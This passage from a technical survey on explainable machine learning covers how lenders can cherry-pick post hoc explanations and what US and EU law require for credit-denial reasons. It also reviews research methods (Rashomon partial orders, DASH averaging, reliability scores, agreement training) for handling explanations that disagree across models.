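Goethals and colleagues describe less noticeable ways to do this. A lender that switches from a bar chart of scores to a counterfactual may attract attention, but changing the settings of one method keeps the format the same. If the method is random, the lender can rerun it until the result is one the lender likes. Goethals and colleagues list avoiding liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and increasing profit as the main motives. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, adds that explanations can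 deceive without bad intent, because of technical limits, users' biases and an organisation's priorities.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable in adversarial settings, but this goes too far for some questions. For example, the question of whether an applicant would have been approved with less debt has one answer, and an auditor with access to the model can check it. Bordt and colleagues reply that an auditor with that much access could test the decisions directly and would hardly need the explanations. That is a fair point about auditors, but applicants rarely have such access.

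Bordt and colleagues recommend inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models for anyone unwilling to leave the lender this discretion. The two trees show that a simple model does not remove the discretion entirely. But if the lender publishes its tree, anyone can read the second reason from it, which is impossible with a large network.

### What the law requires

Neither the US rules on credit denials nor Article 86 of the EU's AI Act prescribes an explanation method.

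The US rules on credit refusals are decades old and apply to every kind of model. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision, and telling them that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. Conditional Shapley values are therefore a risky choice, since they can assign importance to a feature the model never used.

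For credit-scoring systems, the commentary explicitly does not require a particular method, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

These two comparisons can give different reasons. In the loan regression, a steady income is worth 0.5 points and low debt is worth 0.9. The average across all applicants is 0.45 points for each factor, so an applicant who has neither falls equally short on both. Applicants who pass all have the full 0.5 and 0.9, so compared with them, the same applicant falls further short on debt. A lender that gives only one reason could choose either factor under the first comparison but would have to name debt under the second.

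European law was less definite in 2022, when Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the draft AI Act. The final Act, adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation for certain high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 86, the organisation that uses the AI system, such as a lender, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision to anyone who asks and whom the decision significantly harms. The Act does not define "main elements", so it does not settle which comparison the lender should make.

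Under the original timetable, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the core rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. The right would then be in force, but how far it applied in practice would be uncertain.

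The GDPR entitles an applicant refused by a fully automated system to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

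## Combining explanations and training for agreement

An analyst with conflicting explanations can try to reduce the conflict instead of choosing between them. Since 2021, researchers have proposed keeping only what all good models agree on, averaging scores across retrained models, grading each explanation by how much several models agree on it, and training a model so that different methods explain it similarly. Each proposal makes explanations more consistent but has drawbacks, and it is less clear that any of them makes explanations more accurate.

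### Keeping only what all good models agree on

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) keeps a statement about a prediction only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set of near-best models. The statements are about whether a feature's score is positive or negative, or which of two features has the larger score.

In one example, five neural networks were trained on data generated from a formula with four features. The first two, x₁ and x₂, play identical parts in the formula, x₃ has a smaller effect and x₄ has none. All five networks were fairly accurate. Their SHAP values for one input all ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, so the combined ranking does too. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, but the second most accurate did the opposite, so the combined ranking leaves the order of those two features undecided. It omits x₄ because the networks disagreed about whether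 that feature raised or lowered the output. A ranking that leaves some pairs undecided is called a partial order. Averaging the five explanations would have put x₂ (4.65) above x₁ (3.90), although their roles in the formula are identical.

Nobody can list every good model, so Laberge and colleagues calculate the extremes. In a linear regression, the difference between two features' contributions is a weighted sum a·w of the model's weights w. Across the Rashomon set, it ranges over

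a·ŵ ± √(θ × aᵀA⁻¹a)

where ŵ holds the best weights, θ is the extra error the analyst accepts and A is the covariance matrix of the features. If both ends have the same sign, every good model agrees on the order.

The best repayment model gives income and savings a weight of 0.4 each, and a model counts as good if its R² is at most 0.01 lower. For an applicant whose income is two standard deviations above average and whose savings are one above, the best model gives contributions of 0.8 and 0.4. If the features are uncorrelated, income's contribution minus that of savings ranges from 0.18 to 0.62, so all good models rank income first. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference ranges from −0.27 to 1.07, so some good models rank savings first. Both contributions are still positive in every good model.

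The method covers linear and additive regression, random forests and kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to reference examples. For neural networks, the Rashomon set may be too large to estimate. For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least a minimum number of them, which was 798 on census income data. Any two such forests share at least 596 trees, so unanimity among them is a weaker test than it may appear.

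Even so, the forests agreed on only 54% of the statements that a single model would have supported. One model in a thousand is enough to block a statement if it disagrees. Laberge and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that the disagreeing model is also a good one. They add that a lower threshold can produce rankings that aren't transitive. Suppose 90% of models rank income above debt and 90% rank debt above savings. As few as 80% might rank income above savings, so a 90% rule could accept the first two statements and reject the third.

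Laberge and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They fitted kernel regressions to its scores and compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences to a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences and a lower score. The best model attributed part of the gap to race. Among models with up to 2% more loss, some gave race the opposite sign, but age was the most important factor in all of them. As Laberge and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, because the regressions used seven features and COMPAS uses 137.

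### Averaging over retrained models

In boosted trees, whichever of two correlated features gets the early splits tends to keep its lead. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, try to cancel this effect with a procedure called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP):

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, and let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
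2. Keep the models that predict almost as well as the best one.
3. Select up to 30 of these that differ most in the features they rely on.
4. Compute interventional SHAP values for each selected model and average them.
5. Report how much each feature's values vary between the models.

The usual workflow trains 30 models and explains the best one. Plain retraining trains 30 models that differ only in their random seeds and averages their SHAP values. Each procedure was run 50 times, and stability was measured as the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings.

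| Data | Usual workflow | Plain retraining | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, with curves and interactions, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging independently trained models, and the selection steps add less. On the superconductor data, simply averaging the most accurate models was even more stable than DASH, at 0.976. A single XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees, roughly as many as all the DASH models together, was the least stable option on the linear data, at 0.938. DASH took about 3.2 times as long as the usual workflow.

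The fifth step is less useful than it looks because Caraker and colleagues divide a feature's variation across models by its importance, which gives unimportant features high instability scores almost automatically. In their linear simulations, the instability ranking was nearly the reverse of the importance ranking, with a correlation of about −0.99.

#### Why equivalent features tie

Suppose income and savings are interchangeable. Half of the retrained models give income a score of 0.6 and savings 0.2, and the other half do the reverse. Each model scores one feature much higher than the other, but the two features' average scores both approach 0.4 as the number of models grows.

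Averaging brings the scores together without settling their order. One average will usually be slightly ahead by chance, and a fresh set of models is just as likely to put the other one ahead. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie. In their paper on the attribution impossibility, Caraker and colleagues use

Z = mean difference / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models, and treat two features as tied if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. With 25 models, a mean difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, Z is 1, so the features tie.

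A tie can also mean that there were too few models to detect a real difference. Caraker and colleagues estimate that about 120 models are needed to detect the difference between two measurements in the breast tumour data. With 25 models, the order of the two still flipped 29.8% of the time. They claim in their summary that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, but even in their own simulations it was between 3% and 4%.

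Their theorem shows that no complete ranking of features can be true of every good model, so DASH ranks features only partially and allows ties. If five features are interchangeable, it reports a five-way tie rather than one of their 120 possible orders. Any single model does have a correct order, though, so Caraker and colleagues advise anyone debugging a deployed model to report that model's own SHAP values, with a warning that they may change after retraining.

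Analysts can also average over methods instead of models. Caraker and colleagues cite 2024 work by Decker and colleagues on the best weights for combining several attributions. Combining them makes sense only if the methods measure the same thing. For the approved loan applicant, occlusion gives income and debt scores of 1 each, and SHAP gives 0.075 and 0.475. The averages, about 0.54 and 0.74, measure neither the effect of changing one feature nor each feature's contribution to the difference between this decision and the average decision.

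### A reliability score for each case

A stable global ranking can still hide disagreement about individual cases. In the March 2026 comparison of model classes, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for a single prediction. It requires k models that give the case the same label, and it equals the average rank correlation between their SHAP values:

R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φ_i(x), φ_j(x))

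where φ_i(x) is the list of SHAP values from model i, ρ is Spearman's correlation and the sum runs over all pairs of models. Above 0.7, the analyst can report the explanation with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it is tentative. Below 0.5, the analyst should not present any single model's explanation as definitive, and might send the case to a human reviewer.

To validate the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of those below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as these percentages, so they may work less well on other data. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this and calls the score a heuristic.

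The choice of models also affects the score. Four of the five were tree models, so six of the ten pairs compare one tree model with another. If the tree models have correlations of 0.9 with each other but only 0.45 with the regression, the score is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.45)/10 = 0.72. The case then counts as reliable even though the two model classes disagree. Separate averages for within-class and between-class pairs would show the disagreement.

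The paper's worked example also needs correcting. It gives a correlation of 0.30 between the XGBoost and regression explanations for a defendant, but the scores it lists give about 0.66 if a feature missing from one list counts as zero.

The score requires at least two models to compare, so it takes little extra work when an analyst has already trained several to choose between them.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

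The other proposals leave the deployed model alone. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model itself by adding a penalty for disagreement during training. With the sign chosen so that disagreement raises the loss, the network minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × (1 − [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson])

Spearman's and Pearson's correlations both compare two explanations of the same prediction, Spearman's by the order of the scores and Pearson's by their values. The setting λ determines how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ divides the weight between the two correlations. The printed formula adds the correlations, which is presumably a mistake because it would reward disagreement.

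The two explanations are the gradient and integrated gradients. Training requires calculating how a small change in the network's weights would affect the penalty, and this can be done for both methods. Ranks change in jumps, so Schwarzschild and colleagues replace them with a smooth approximation.

They tested small networks on three datasets with six or seven features each. With μ at 0.75, the accuracies were:

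| Data | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss acceptable as long as the network beats the logistic regression. It does so throughout this table, but not in every setting they tried. On the housing data, a network trained with Pearson's correlation alone and λ at 0.5 reached only 80.3%.

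Agreement also rose between methods not used in training. On new housing data, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME put in the same order rose from 56% to 79%. Random rankings would give 50%. For the two methods used in training, the share rose from 87% to 96%.

The networks became more linear. But making networks more linear by penalising large weights hardly improved agreement, perhaps partly because slope and contribution methods can rank features differently even on a linear model.

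To check that the explanations were still informative, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often one of these ranked among the five most important. On the bank data, training for agreement lowered the rate for SmoothGrad from 43.1% to 0.1%. On the housing data, it raised the rate for SHAP from 8.7% to 20.4%, and raised it at least slightly for four of the other five methods. They conclude that the training doesn't corrupt explanations, but the housing results don't support this.

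### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

Agreement between models or methods is evidence that they are right only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. For example, a method that ranked income first, debt second and savings third for every model would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing, because its ranking would not depend on the model.

Models with a common flaw don't meet this condition. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, linear models agreed with one another more than models in any other class did, but none can represent a curved effect or an interaction. In the earlier example with the target x₁² + x₂, the best linear model ignores x₁, and slightly worse ones give it small positive or negative weights. A partial order over linear models would therefore leave out x₁, even for inputs where it matters most.

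More flexible models can also share a misleading explanation. Every accurate model may give a suppressor variable a high score, and their agreement makes it more tempting to interpret that score as a finding about the target.

For one woman with a low predicted income in the census data, Laberge and colleagues found that gender had a score near zero in every forest they considered. They suggest that a company could use such a result in court to argue that none of its models relied on gender. But the forests also used the relationship feature, which reveals the sex of married people, so all of them could have used that information even though gender itself scored near zero.

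An importance ranking can also be stable because the method is insensitive. On the breast tumour data, a random forest's ranking had a stability of 0.922, almost as high as DASH's, but Caraker and colleagues found that removing features barely affected its scores. As they point out, their accuracy test favours methods that spread credit evenly, because they defined the true importance of correlated features as equal.

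Training for agreement makes agreement even weaker evidence. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe consensus as a sanity check, but passing a check is less informative when the network was trained to pass it. The random-feature test is more useful because the researchers know which features are irrelevant.

Agreement is more convincing when the models have different weaknesses. In the polymer fibre study, 21 varied models all ranked concentration first, which is better evidence than the same result from 21 retrained copies of one boosted model. But all 21 were trained on data from the same experiments, so they could have learned the same chance pattern.

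### Explaining one model or learning about the data

Suppose a lender deploys a model with weights of 0.62 for income and 0.18 for savings, and an equally accurate alternative has the weights reversed. An applicant is one standard deviation below average on both features. In the deployed model, income lowers the score by 0.62 and savings by 0.18. Averaged over the two models, each feature lowers the score by 0.40. An applicant given that average would wrongly conclude that savings mattered as much as income in the deployed model.

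SHAP values are an exception. They are linear in the model, so averaging them over several models gives exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages those models' outputs. A lender that deploys the averaged model can use the averaged SHAP values to explain it.

The usual reply to this objection is that stability matters when the aim is to learn about the world. If income and savings swap ranks whenever someone retrains the model, their order reflects the training run and can't be a finding about borrowers. This is a good reason to average across models, and Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models tends to learn. But while averaging reduces errors that differ between models, it can't remove errors that all the models share or show that an association is causal.

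Someone studying borrowers should therefore use several model classes and report features as tied when the data can't separate them. A partial order is safer when a false claim could do serious harm, such as when a hospital is deciding which risk factor to treat. Averages are more useful when the size of an effect matters. The reliability score can identify individual cases whose explanations depend heavily on the model. Training for agreement is poorly suited to studying borrowers because the penalty pulls the network away from the function that best fits the data.

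A lender explaining a decision needs scores or counterfactuals from the deployed model, computed with a comparison chosen in advance. Training for agreement might help if the lender hasn't yet settled on a model and wants the explanation to depend less on the method. The lender can use partial orders and reliability scores to see whether another good model would have led to different reasons. But a low reliability score doesn't justify withholding the explanation, because the refusal was based on one particular model, and the reasons for that model's output may be clear.
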